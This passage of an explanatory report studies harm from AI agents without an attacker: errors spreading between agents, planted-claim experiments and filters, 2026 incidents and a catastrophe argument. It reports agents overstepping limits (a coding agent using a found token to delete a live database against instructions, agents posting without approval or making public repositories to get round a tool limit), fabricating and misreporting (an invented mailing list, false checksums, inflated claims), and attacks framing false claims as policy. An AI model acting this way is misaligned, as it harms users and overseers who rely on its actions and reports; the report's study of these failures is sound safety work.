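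A protocol works better if software enforces it. Du and colleagues built a system in which agents respond to failures by proposing rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes code that others depend on. Once the group adopts a rule, the system assigns the reviewer and can block a change that lacks the review. The researchers then tested the same rules with new agents on new projects. The agents' code behaved correctly in 25.4% of checks without any rules, 34.6% when the agents could read the rules, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them. On the 47 *CooperBench* tasks, a pair using this system succeeded 28 times, compared with 26 for a single agent. A difference of two tasks could be luck, but the pair no longer did worse than a single agent.

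A team with enforced coordination rules used about 70% more tokens per run than a similar team without them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that in larger groups, structured coordination can make up for this extra use by limiting communication overhead.

Rate limits suit the job queue, where the harm comes from the number of requests and not from their content. The queue could accept at most one request a minute from each agent. An agent that had been asking 30 times a second would then go from 1,800 requests a minute to one. The queue enforces the limit, so this requires no goodwill or foresight from the agents. The limit needs some randomness, since copies of one model may all retry at the start of the minute. It also doesn't prioritize requests, so a clinic that used one would want a separate route for emergencies.

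None of these remedies resolves contradictory orders, such as the clinic's orders to fill every slot and to hold the uninsured ones. Clear roles only make it easier to see which agent is undoing the other's work. Somebody with authority over both has to decide which order gives way. If nobody does, the agents need an instruction to stop and ask a person when they find that another agent has reversed their work, ideally the first time it happens.

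## Errors that spread from agent to agent

Propagated error occurs when one agent gets something wrong and other agents build on it. It can cause harm even when the team divides its work perfectly. In the best-documented case, four agents spent four days trying to recover a list of contacts that one of them had made up.

### The contact list that never existed

The four agents belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment by AI Digest, which tracks what AI agents can do. Agents from several companies each get a computer, internet access and a place in a group chat that human visitors can join. In May 2025 the agents' goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. By June the group was OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, all now old models.

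AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 invented a 93-person mailing list, for no apparent reason, and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. According to Reid and colleagues, the other agents took the file as evidence that a list had existed and had since become corrupted. All four agents then tried to recover it. A timeline of the project, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, adds that o3 reported checksums (short codes computed from a file's contents) for files that didn't exist, though an AI model wrote that summary and may have made mistakes.

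Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. According to AI Digest's recap, the agents eventually recognised that there was no list, but Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in after every agent had spent more than eight hours on the search.

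The loss was small, and 23 people came to the event. But the case fits the definition of harm with no adversary, because nobody planted the list or wanted the agents to waste their time. o3 might have pursued the list it invented even if it had worked alone, but the other three lost hours only because they accepted what another agent told them. The error spread even though the agents ran on models from three companies.

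### How a guess becomes a fact

The way the agents remember things partly explains this. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the Village as an outside observer. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. This process tends to preserve conclusions better than the doubts that came with them. The agent then starts its next session from the summary and treats it as settled.

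The same thing could happen in the clinic without anybody inventing anything:

1. A patient mentions a new job. The intake agent writes in the shared notes, "New job, so the old insurance may have ended."
2. The notes agent condenses a page of remarks into a summary and shortens this one to "Insurance ended."
3. The billing agent can't confirm that the insurer will pay. It reads the summary, puts a hold on the patient's slot and writes, "On hold, insurance ended."
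4. The notes agent updates the summary. It now has two entries that agree, so it writes, "Insurance ended, confirmed by billing."
5. The scheduling agent gives the slot to someone else. The patient, whose new employer provided insurance from the first day, waits three more weeks.

The billing agent's entry in step 3 came from the summary, so it provides no new evidence. It looks like a second source, though, and the notes agent can't tell otherwise from the text alone. By step 5 the guess appears as a confirmed fact, and a receptionist who doubts it will find several records that agree with it.

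Agents can also start to treat their own efforts as evidence. Kozobarich describes Village agents that hallucinated a document, searched for it for a day, and interpreted human corrections as gaslighting. Their logs recorded the search but contained no evidence that the document existed.

Errors can grow as well as spread. In a project to reduce global poverty, Village agents built a web tool that checks which benefits a person can claim. The charity Heifer International sent them a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as "social proof" that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of over 100 million people.

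Agents' errors can reach outsiders who might rely on them. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

### Three illustrative calculations

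Simple arithmetic shows what determines whether an error stays small. The numbers in this part are invented for illustration.

If any uncorrected error spoils the result, a job with ten steps that are each right 98% of the time succeeds only about 82% of the time ($0.98^{10}$), about the same as the chain of 20 handoffs at 99%. If each error has a 50% chance of being caught before it does damage, the effective reliability per step rises to 99% and the chance of success to about 90%. In practice, some steps matter more than others. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the largest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

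The second calculation is about spread. Suppose every agent that carries an error passes it to four others, half of them adopt it, and checks catch 30% of those adoptions before the new carriers pass it on. Each carrier then creates

$$4 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.3) = 1.4$$

new carriers on average, and the error grows. If the checks catch 60%, the number falls to 0.8 and the error dies out. The break-even point is 50%. Checks that miss two errors in five can therefore still stop an error from spreading, although on average it will reach five agents, including the first, before it disappears. In a clinic with four agents an error soon runs out of agents to reach, so this calculation matters more for large systems.

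The third calculation concerns reviewers. Suppose 5% of an agent's entries are wrong and a reviewer misses 10% of the errors. Only 0.5% of entries are then wrong after review. But suppose the reviewer shares the author's blind spot on half of the errors, and so never catches those. The remaining error rate is

$$2.5\% + (2.5\% \times 0.1) = 2.75\%$$

The review now removes less than half of the errors instead of nine tenths. This problem is likely when both agents run on the same model, and the same flaw could also make separate systems fail together. Using a different model helps less than one might hope. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of over 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four options, they would match by chance about 33% of the time.

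### How far planted errors spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, turn the second calculation into a model of a particular team. They track one false claim. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the claim in round $t$, $\beta$ the chance that reading one carrier's output makes an agent adopt it, and $\delta$ the chance that a carrier drops it. If $N(i)$ is the set of agents whose output agent $i$ reads, then

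$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j \in N(i)}\big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

The first term covers carriers that keep the claim. The second covers agents that didn't have it and pick it up from at least one agent they read. While carriers are still rare, the error grows if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

Here $A$ is a table of which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, measures how strongly those connections multiply a signal. If every agent reads $k$ others, $\rho(A) = k$. For four clinic agents that all read one another, $\rho(A) = 3$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ an error would grow unless each agent carrying it had at least a 30% chance of dropping it each round.

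This condition is useful for comparing designs, but it doesn't cover every way an error can do damage. In a strictly one-way chain, $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the condition never holds, yet an error at the start can still reach the end. Xie and colleagues call their risk indicator a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

The researchers wanted to study natural errors, such as hallucinations or out-of-date information, but these occur too irregularly to measure consistently, so they planted one. They tested teams built with six popular toolkits, putting an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. When the researchers fitted their model to different team structures, $\delta$ never exceeded 0.025, meaning that agents almost never dropped the error once they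 had it.

In teams where one agent coordinates the rest, errors spread much further when they started with the coordinator. In the toolkits LangGraph and CrewAI, an error planted with the coordinator reached all the agents, while one planted with a worker reached 9.7% of them in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The clinic has no coordinator, but the notes agent is in a similar position because the other three read its summaries.

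These results probably overstate how readily natural errors spread, because the researchers put the notice in the agents' instructions, which agents are supposed to follow. A colleague's mistaken remark has less authority. The same study also simulated attacks in which an attacker inserted a false claim into the agents' ordinary messages. When the attacker just stated the claim, it seldom reached the final product, except in one setting, where it did so 46.7% of the time. When the attacker presented it as company policy or as verified by an administrator, it reached the final product in 85% to 100% of cases with five of the six toolkits.

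How authoritative an error sounds seems to affect its spread as much as the connections between agents do. An error can come to sound authoritative without an attacker. In the clinic, "Insurance may have ended" would probably not spread far, but it might if an agent reworded it as "Insurance ended, confirmed by billing."

Xie and colleagues also found that a correction at the second message left 1.0 rounds of polluted work, and one at the sixth left 3.9. They count the bad material that agents produced before the correction, which is naturally greater when the correction comes later, so the result doesn't show that agents resist late corrections. The Village agents did resist them.

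### A filter for unconfirmed claims

As a defence, the study proposes a program that sits between the agents and breaks every message into individual claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, along with the conflicting evidence. The rest are uncertain. In "speed" mode the program forwards them with a warning, in "strict" mode it checks all of them against outside evidence, and in "balanced" mode it checks only those from influential agents.

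| Defence | Runs with no planted error in the final product | Runs with a usable, error-free product | Tokens per such product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Most of the benefit comes from the cheapest mode. The figures are averages over three toolkits, and the worst single result for the speed mode was 58.3%. An existing tool that screens whole messages kept the error out in 79% of runs, but only 11% of runs produced a usable product, mostly because the tool stopped the work.

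The most useful result for a clinic is that the filter did little in this test unless it could block false claims. When the step that blocks a false claim and sends it back was switched off, only 3.1% of runs ended free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all. The filter still detected problems and used a lot of tokens, but the agents carried on regardless.

All the defence results come from planted attacks. A filter might do better on natural errors, since nobody has designed them to be convincing. It might also do worse, because the researchers had built a knowledge base for checking claims, and a clinic may have nothing comparable for checking a patient's remark about a new job.

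### Correct answers that leave false information behind

A team can also give the right answer while its shared records are wrong. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Answers, Wrong States* with cases from healthcare and disaster response. They divided a complete and reliable description of each case among several agents, then gave one agent misleading evidence and added misleading facts to the background that all the agents could read. The agents discussed the case and answered a question about it.

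The researchers scored whether the team identified the agent with the misleading evidence, how accurate a record of the case it produced, and whether it answered correctly. Over seven models and three sets of cases, teams answered correctly 64.7% of the time, but their records scored only 43.1% and they identified the misleading source 14.3% of the time. On one set of medical cases, two of the stronger models did as follows, with and without a remedy called ReGround:

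| Model and method | Misleading source identified | Score of the shared record | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary discussion | 10.9% | 33.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5, ReGround | 55.6% | 78.7% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, ordinary discussion | 14.4% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, ReGround | 67.6% | 81.8% | 90.0% |

A clinic that looked only at the last column would think GPT-5 was doing well without the remedy and wouldn't notice how unreliable its records were.

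The gap probably exists because answering a question requires only part of the record. With GPT-4o and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the false facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations for wrong answers and 14% to 19% of those for right answers. The teams that answered correctly mostly had not used the false facts, but they had left them in the record for the next reader.

To see whether false information matters later, the researchers took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but false information remained, and asked for a broader plan covering diagnosis, immediate treatment and next steps. In 43 cases the plan was inconsistent with one written from the reliable record. Some of these inconsistencies may be ordinary variation between two plans by a language model, but the rate is high for cases that the agents had supposedly got right. In the clinic, a false allergy in the summary won't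 affect the booking of a visit, but it could affect what the doctor prescribes at that visit.

Wan and colleagues planted the false facts and designed them to support a particular wrong answer, so their rates don't apply directly to ordinary operation. In one comparison without false information, they divided reliable facts among GPT-4o agents. The record's score fell from 88.2% to 58.0%, while the share of correct answers fell only from 94.3% to 87.8%. The records scored lower because they lacked facts, much as groups often overlook a decisive fact that only one member knows.

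In ReGround, the agents first compare their private evidence and look for conflicts, and the system sets aside the source with the least support from the others. It then checks the shared background one fact at a time against the remaining sources and removes whatever they don't support before answering the question. The main test was easier than real life because exactly one agent had misleading evidence and the method was built to find one. ReGround still helped when several agents had misleading evidence, raising performance from 45.2% to 60.8%.

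The researchers also found that agents did worse when they read corrupted background before discussing their own evidence than when they read it afterwards. Reading reliable background early brought little benefit. The clinic's agents might therefore do better to read the patient's message before the summary.

### Groups also correct errors

Errors can also decrease along a chain of agents. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made by themselves. They ran 500 chains in which each agent saw the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In chains of three, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

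Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed or softened doubtful claims but lost some true ones too. The score is rather rough because it treats any claim that doesn't resemble a fact on a reference list as unsupported, even if it is true.

Automatic scoring can also mistake a correction for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined an experiment in which three agents plan a trip and some of them receive false facts. A message saying that a teammate has the wrong airport also names that airport, and the automated judge counted such messages as hallucinations. In a study with this flaw, errors would seem to spread most in the teams that were best at pointing them out. Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by not counting explicit rejections.

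It makes more sense to count both effects. Alballa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *COMED*, let one model answer a question, had it exchange summaries of its reasoning with other models, and recorded how often a wrong answer became right and how often a right answer became wrong. Nobody planted any errors. Let $q$ be the share of first answers that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong answers that collaboration puts right, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Collaboration is a net gain when

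$$q\,r > (1-q)\,h$$

Suppose collaboration repairs 40% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If a model's initial answers are wrong 40% of the time, collaboration repairs 16 answers in 100 and spoils 6. At 20%, it repairs 8 and spoils 8, and at 10%, it repairs 4 and spoils 9. So collaboration that helps a weak model can harm a strong one, which may partly explain why teams tend to reduce accuracy when a single agent already does well.

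The experiments used small open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. Having the models collaborate on every question led to a net loss in 10 of 16 settings. But in one test, two models working together solved 14.2% of the questions that neither had answered correctly in any separate attempt. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky, since the questions were multiple-choice.

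COMED is a method for deciding when models should collaborate. The first model answers several times. If its answers disagree, other models join in. If they agree, the system accepts the answer unless another model looks like a strong alternative for that question, in which case it queries that model too. Full collaboration then follows only if the second model confidently disagrees. This produced a net gain in all 16 settings, averaging 4.6 percentage points. In the best setting, collaboration corrected 14.8 answers in every 100 and made 4.1 wrong.

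The evidence for stronger models is limited. On 160 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-5.5 got 37 right alone, 43 when it collaborated on every question, and 45 when it collaborated selectively. The difference between 43 and 45 could easily be luck. All of these tests also involve a single answer, whereas an agent in the clinic that accepts a wrong correction will write it down for others to use.

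### Remedies for propagated error

Four remedies act at different points in the chain from guess to harm, and they work better together than separately.

Recording the source of every claim would help most with false confirmation. If the clinic's summary noted that "Insurance ended" came from the intake agent's guess about one message, an ordinary program could trace the billing agent's entry to the same guess and count one source instead of two. In the Village, a label showing that Sonnet had created the empty file at o3's request, with no data, would have distinguished it from a real export. But a record helps only if somebody uses it. Kozobarich observed that the Village agents wrote exhaustive histories and rarely returned to them, and Xie and colleagues' filter had almost no effect when it couldn't block.

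Structured handoffs intervene earlier, when an agent first passes on a guess as fact. The clinic could replace the sentence about insurance with a field that allows only "insurer confirmed", "patient reported" or "agent's guess", and have the software refuse to change the value without new evidence. Empty fields also let the receiving agent see what information is missing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that passes on a request for a flight to Sydney without a departure airport. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong city. With a form, it would see the blanks and ask. A form takes little work to set up, and the clinic should probably start there. But it doesn't ensure that entries are true, and an agent could still enter 93 contacts in a valid field.

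A different model can catch some of these false entries. This works best if the reviewer reads the patient's original message and reaches its own conclusion before it sees the author's, because otherwise it may just agree. Different models still share many errors, so the clinic should check against a source outside the group when it can. For example, a call to the insurer is better evidence about the patient's job than three agents' opinions. The COMED results also suggest that reviewers shouldn't be able to overwrite every entry they doubt, because some of those entries will be right.

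A clinic that can't check all of its agents' work has to choose which parts to check. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same tasks with and without a planted error, measured how strongly each agent reacted, and used these separate measurements to predict how much the error would change the team's final output. Their predicted ranking of situations had a correlation of 0.84 with the real one, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They then used similar measurements to choose one agent to receive retrieved evidence about the question, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. The tests used three Qwen models and question-answering tasks, so the clinic shouldn't expect the same gain. It could still copy the method by planting a harmless error in a test copy of its system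 and seeing which agent passes it on.

The last remedy is to return to a known good state after finding an error. The clinic could save the shared notes every night and restore Monday's version if a false entry appeared on Tuesday. It would lose Tuesday's correct entries too, unless it had recorded which ones depended on the false one. It would also have to clear the agents' own memories. Deleting Sonnet's empty file wouldn't have been enough in the Village, because other agents had already recorded that the list existed and could have recreated the file. Restoring the notes also can't undo events outside the system, so someone would still have to phone the patient who lost the slot.

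## Real incidents and whether such harm could be catastrophic

Companies have already had to undo agents' mistakes in live systems, with mixed success. In several well-known cases from 2026, there was no attacker and the agent was doing a routine task. Most of these cases involved only one agent.

### Four incidents without an attacker

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, an account from PocketOS's cloud host Railway, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The token gave access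 to the whole account, and Railway's programming interface carried out deletions immediately, although its web dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo them.

The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, describes customers who cannot run their businesses without the software. The same command also made the backups look unavailable. But Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and it recovered all the data. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

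In March 2026, flawed advice from an AI agent at Meta led to an exposure of company data. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026) reports that the agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, when an employee followed the advice, a large amount of company data became visible to engineers who had no permission to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

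*PixelLeak* (2026), by the security company Glow, describes the clearest case with several agents. It reports that over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations were on public pages of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers had asked their agents to show reviewers what a change looked like. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) explains that GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images until September, and that images stored in a private repository (a project's folder) appeared broken to reviewers. The agents got round this by creating public repositories. One set of images showed a utility company's billing records.

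At one software company, Glow found that the habit spread from agent to agent. In early July, several engineers' agents started putting their screenshots on public pages. A week later, over a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions they could load for each new job. They uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product, and written summaries of unreleased features. A company can take such material down but can't recall copies others have made. Glow has not said whether any outsiders downloaded the images.

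The fourth case is a leak by a single agent. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the computer's environment variables, settings that often include credentials, and leaked live passwords. Such a leak can't be undone, so the usual remedy is to replace every exposed password.

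### How many involved more than one agent

Only PixelLeak clearly involved more than one agent, but the basic mistake didn't require cooperation. In Glow's own test, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 created a public repository to show a new header colour for a Minesweeper game. Sharing the method as a skill probably made the leak at the software company larger. The Meta case resembles a propagated error, except that a person rather than another agent accepted the mistake.

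These incidents are therefore good evidence that agents can do harm with no attacker, but weak evidence that cooperation between agents makes such harm worse, a claim that still rests mostly on experiments. The AI Village's imaginary contact list did involve several agents, but it wasted little more than the agents' time.

The most prominent incidents involving many agents don't fit the definition. Anderson lists three: the intrusion into Hugging Face, Claude Mythos 5's attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during a UK government test, and a spying campaign in which hackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks for Claude sub-agents. In the first two, the agents chose a harmful act as a means to their goal. In the third, the hackers intended harm.

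Investigators may also miss the role of cooperation. If an agent deletes a database, an engineer can usually find out which agent did it. But the engineer can only learn that the agent relied on another agent's mistaken note if someone kept the messages between them and reads them. Some incidents recorded as single-agent could therefore have involved several agents, though there is no way to tell how many.

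### What incident counts can show

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security company Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. They started from 7,246 public records of AI incidents between September 2023 and May 2026, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand.

The count of 188 is uncertain. Halamish and Tokarev also use that number for a different group, cases that affected live business systems, and their three categories add up to 218. They list three separate incidents in which agents stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000, one of them in a multi-agent system. Three unrelated bills are unlikely to be the same size, so some of these may be reports of the same incident. They don't report how many of the 188 cases involved more than one agent.

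Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a steep rise. But the number of published cases depends on three things:

$$\text{published cases} = \text{agents in use} \times \text{harm per agent} \times \text{share of harms that people report}$$

Companies adopted coding agents quickly during this period, and journalists became more interested in their failures. The count could therefore have risen even if each agent had become safer.

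Some published reports of AI agents causing harm are also wrong. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, from unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of a reality show. On 14 October, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) described the claim as disputed, but the next day *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) used it as an example of AI "screwing something up". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found that human error was to blame and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The producers had to re-edit the series from the surviving raw footage, and the launch moved to 2027.

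Incident databases don't always include later corrections. Railway recovered PocketOS's deleted data, but the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database carries an early report that PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup and that recovery would take weeks. Halamish and Tokarev repeated the claim of permanent loss a month after the recovery. Any count based on these records, whether or not an AI model sorts them, risks including repeated errors.

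Other biases make the counts too low. A deleted database is hard to hide, but a company can fix a leak quietly or never notice it. Halamish and Tokarev found 65 cases of deletion and only 22 of exposed data, and they acknowledge that exposure is probably under-reported. Four months later, Glow reported leaks at over 300 organisations. Glow and Halamish and Tokarev's company both sell products that address the problem they measured, and Glow hasn't published its method, so neither company's count is a reliable estimate of how often agents cause harm.

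### The argument that it could be catastrophic

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, meaning here mass deaths or the lasting loss of something a whole country depends on, such as electricity or medical care. The argument that ordinary operation could lead to one has four premises:

1. Many systems run on the same model, so one flaw can affect them all.
2. The systems are tightly linked, so a failure in one quickly disrupts others.
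3. The systems act faster than people can intervene.
4. There is no attack, so nothing sets off an alarm.

If all four are true, an ordinary mistake could do widespread damage before anyone stopped it. For the damage to be catastrophic, the systems must also control something vital, and the harm must be hard to undo. If a million agents misfiled their users' photos at the same moment, the failure would be widespread but not catastrophic.

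### Many systems with one flaw

Suppose ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is $0.01^{10}$, or 1 in $10^{20}$, so this would almost certainly never happen.

Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that hits all ten at once, such as a flaw in the underlying model. This is a common-cause failure. If $q$ is each system's chance of failing, $\beta$ the share of failures with a common cause and $n$ the number of systems, then

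$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^n$$

The first term is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, and the second is negligible. All ten systems now fail together about once in 1,000 days, or roughly every three years.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all ten fail on the same day |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
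| 50% | 1 in 200 |

Adding more systems barely changes the last three rows, because the common cause affects every system. Routine statistics wouldn't reveal the danger. At least one system fails on about 9.6% of days if failures are independent, and on 8.7% if 10% of each system's failures come from a common cause, so the daily record looks slightly better when there is a common cause.

For example, ten clinics might use a model that starts reading 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April after an update. All ten would then book patients for the wrong day. The best objection is that real deployments differ. A clinic that writes out month names would avoid the problem, as would one using another company's model, unless that model made the same mistake.

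Using a variety of models helps, but PixelLeak shows that it doesn't prevent every shared failure. The agents that Glow found ran on several models, yet they adopted similar workarounds because they faced the same limitation in GitHub's tool. A common cause can therefore be in the tools around a model as well as the model itself. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports a simpler example. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves commands that a user has approved, including any passwords in them. This one feature exposed 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

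Ordinary software has already had much larger failures from a single shared cause, without any attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. Because computers run different security software, the update crashed fewer than 1% of all Windows machines.

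The evidence supports the premise that one cause can make many systems fail, but it doesn't provide a value for $\beta$ among deployed agents. The formula is also rather pessimistic because it assumes that a common cause always makes every system fail.

### Tight links between systems

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is the classic account of how linked systems fail. Perrow argues that a system with two properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if every part is good and everyone is careful. The first property is that its parts can interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see. The second is that the parts are tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack and no time to stop and think. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may still be rare.

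Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators thought this meant the valve had closed. Other readings suggested too much water in the system, so the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The clinic's agents could make a similar mistake if they read "confirmed by billing" as confirmation from the insurer.

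High-reliability organisations are the best counterexample. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other operations that look dangerous on Perrow's account but have few serious accidents. These organisations train constantly, encourage people to report their own errors, and let those closest to a problem act on it. Even a junior sailor can stop a landing on a carrier. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, and his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) documents a series of near misses with American nuclear weapons, which were also managed by organisations with a strong safety record.

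A firm that uses agents could copy many of these practices and rehearse failures in simulation far more often than a ship's crew can. But if it replaces its model every few months, it has much less time to learn how its system fails than air traffic controllers, who have had decades.

Tight links between agents are also less common today than they would have to be for the argument to hold. Reid and colleagues found that few organisations outside coding had deliberately connected their agents. The clinic's four agents are fairly tightly linked to one another, but not to those of the clinic across town. Tight links could quickly become more common if agents from different firms begin to deal with each other routinely.

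### Faster than people can intervene

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*:

1. A large investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the market. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
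2. High-frequency traders' programs bought many of the contracts and soon sold them on, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster, although there were few real buyers.
4. The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise.

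In step 3, if each contract the program sells leads to $m$ trades in the next minute, the feedback alone accelerates selling when $0.09\,m > 1$, or when $m$ is more than about 11. The program's rule was reasonable in a market where volume reflects real demand, and the other programs were also working as designed.

Shares of individual companies fell too, some to a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% above or below their earlier values. The crash isn't a pure case of harm without an adversary, though. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the same futures market, and people still disagree about how much his trading contributed to the crash.

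Language-model agents are slower than trading programs, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Agents can also make a failure worse while trying to fix it. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it.

The best objection is that people don't have to be fast if the agents have to wait for them. A clinic could require a person's approval before any agent deletes a record or cancels treatment. It couldn't require approval for everything, because if its agents take 1,000 actions a day and each approval takes two minutes, each day's approvals would take 33 hours. But few of those actions are hard to reverse, and requiring approval for only those few might be enough.

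The checkpoints have to be part of the software. The PocketOS agent ignored an instruction not to take destructive actions without permission. Involving a person isn't always enough either, since a Meta employee carried out the agent's bad advice. The flash crash suggests that automatic brakes can work where human reactions are too slow. The evidence therefore supports the premise about speed for systems without such brakes, but gives no reason to think designers can't add them.

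### No attack to set off an alarm

Security software mostly looks for intruders, so it can miss mistakes by agents, which usually have authorised access. Railway's system accepted the PocketOS deletion request because it carried a valid token. In the PixelLeak cases, the images were usually in developers' personal accounts, where their employers' security teams didn't see them. The software company's agents began posting in early July, and Glow started contacting the affected organisations on 9 September.

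People can notice a disaster even when no intruder alarm goes off. PocketOS's customers noticed at once that their bookings were missing. An honest agent also doesn't hide what it did, and the PocketOS agent explained its actions when asked. This makes sudden, visible failures much easier to deal with than an attack.

Leaks and false records can go unnoticed for longer. If a false allergy entry spread through the records of a thousand hospitals, no systems would go down, and each hospital might treat its first few bad prescriptions as isolated errors. The claim that no alarm would be raised is well supported for harms like these, which can build up before anyone connects the cases.

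### Whether people could undo the damage

Backups are the strongest argument against catastrophe from deleted data. PocketOS recovered everything, thanks to offsite copies, after an agent had apparently destroyed both its database and its backups. The command that deleted the database had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable. When an agent can delete backups with the same token as the original, the same failure can destroy both. Backups can also fail when no AI is involved, as in the Swedish television case.

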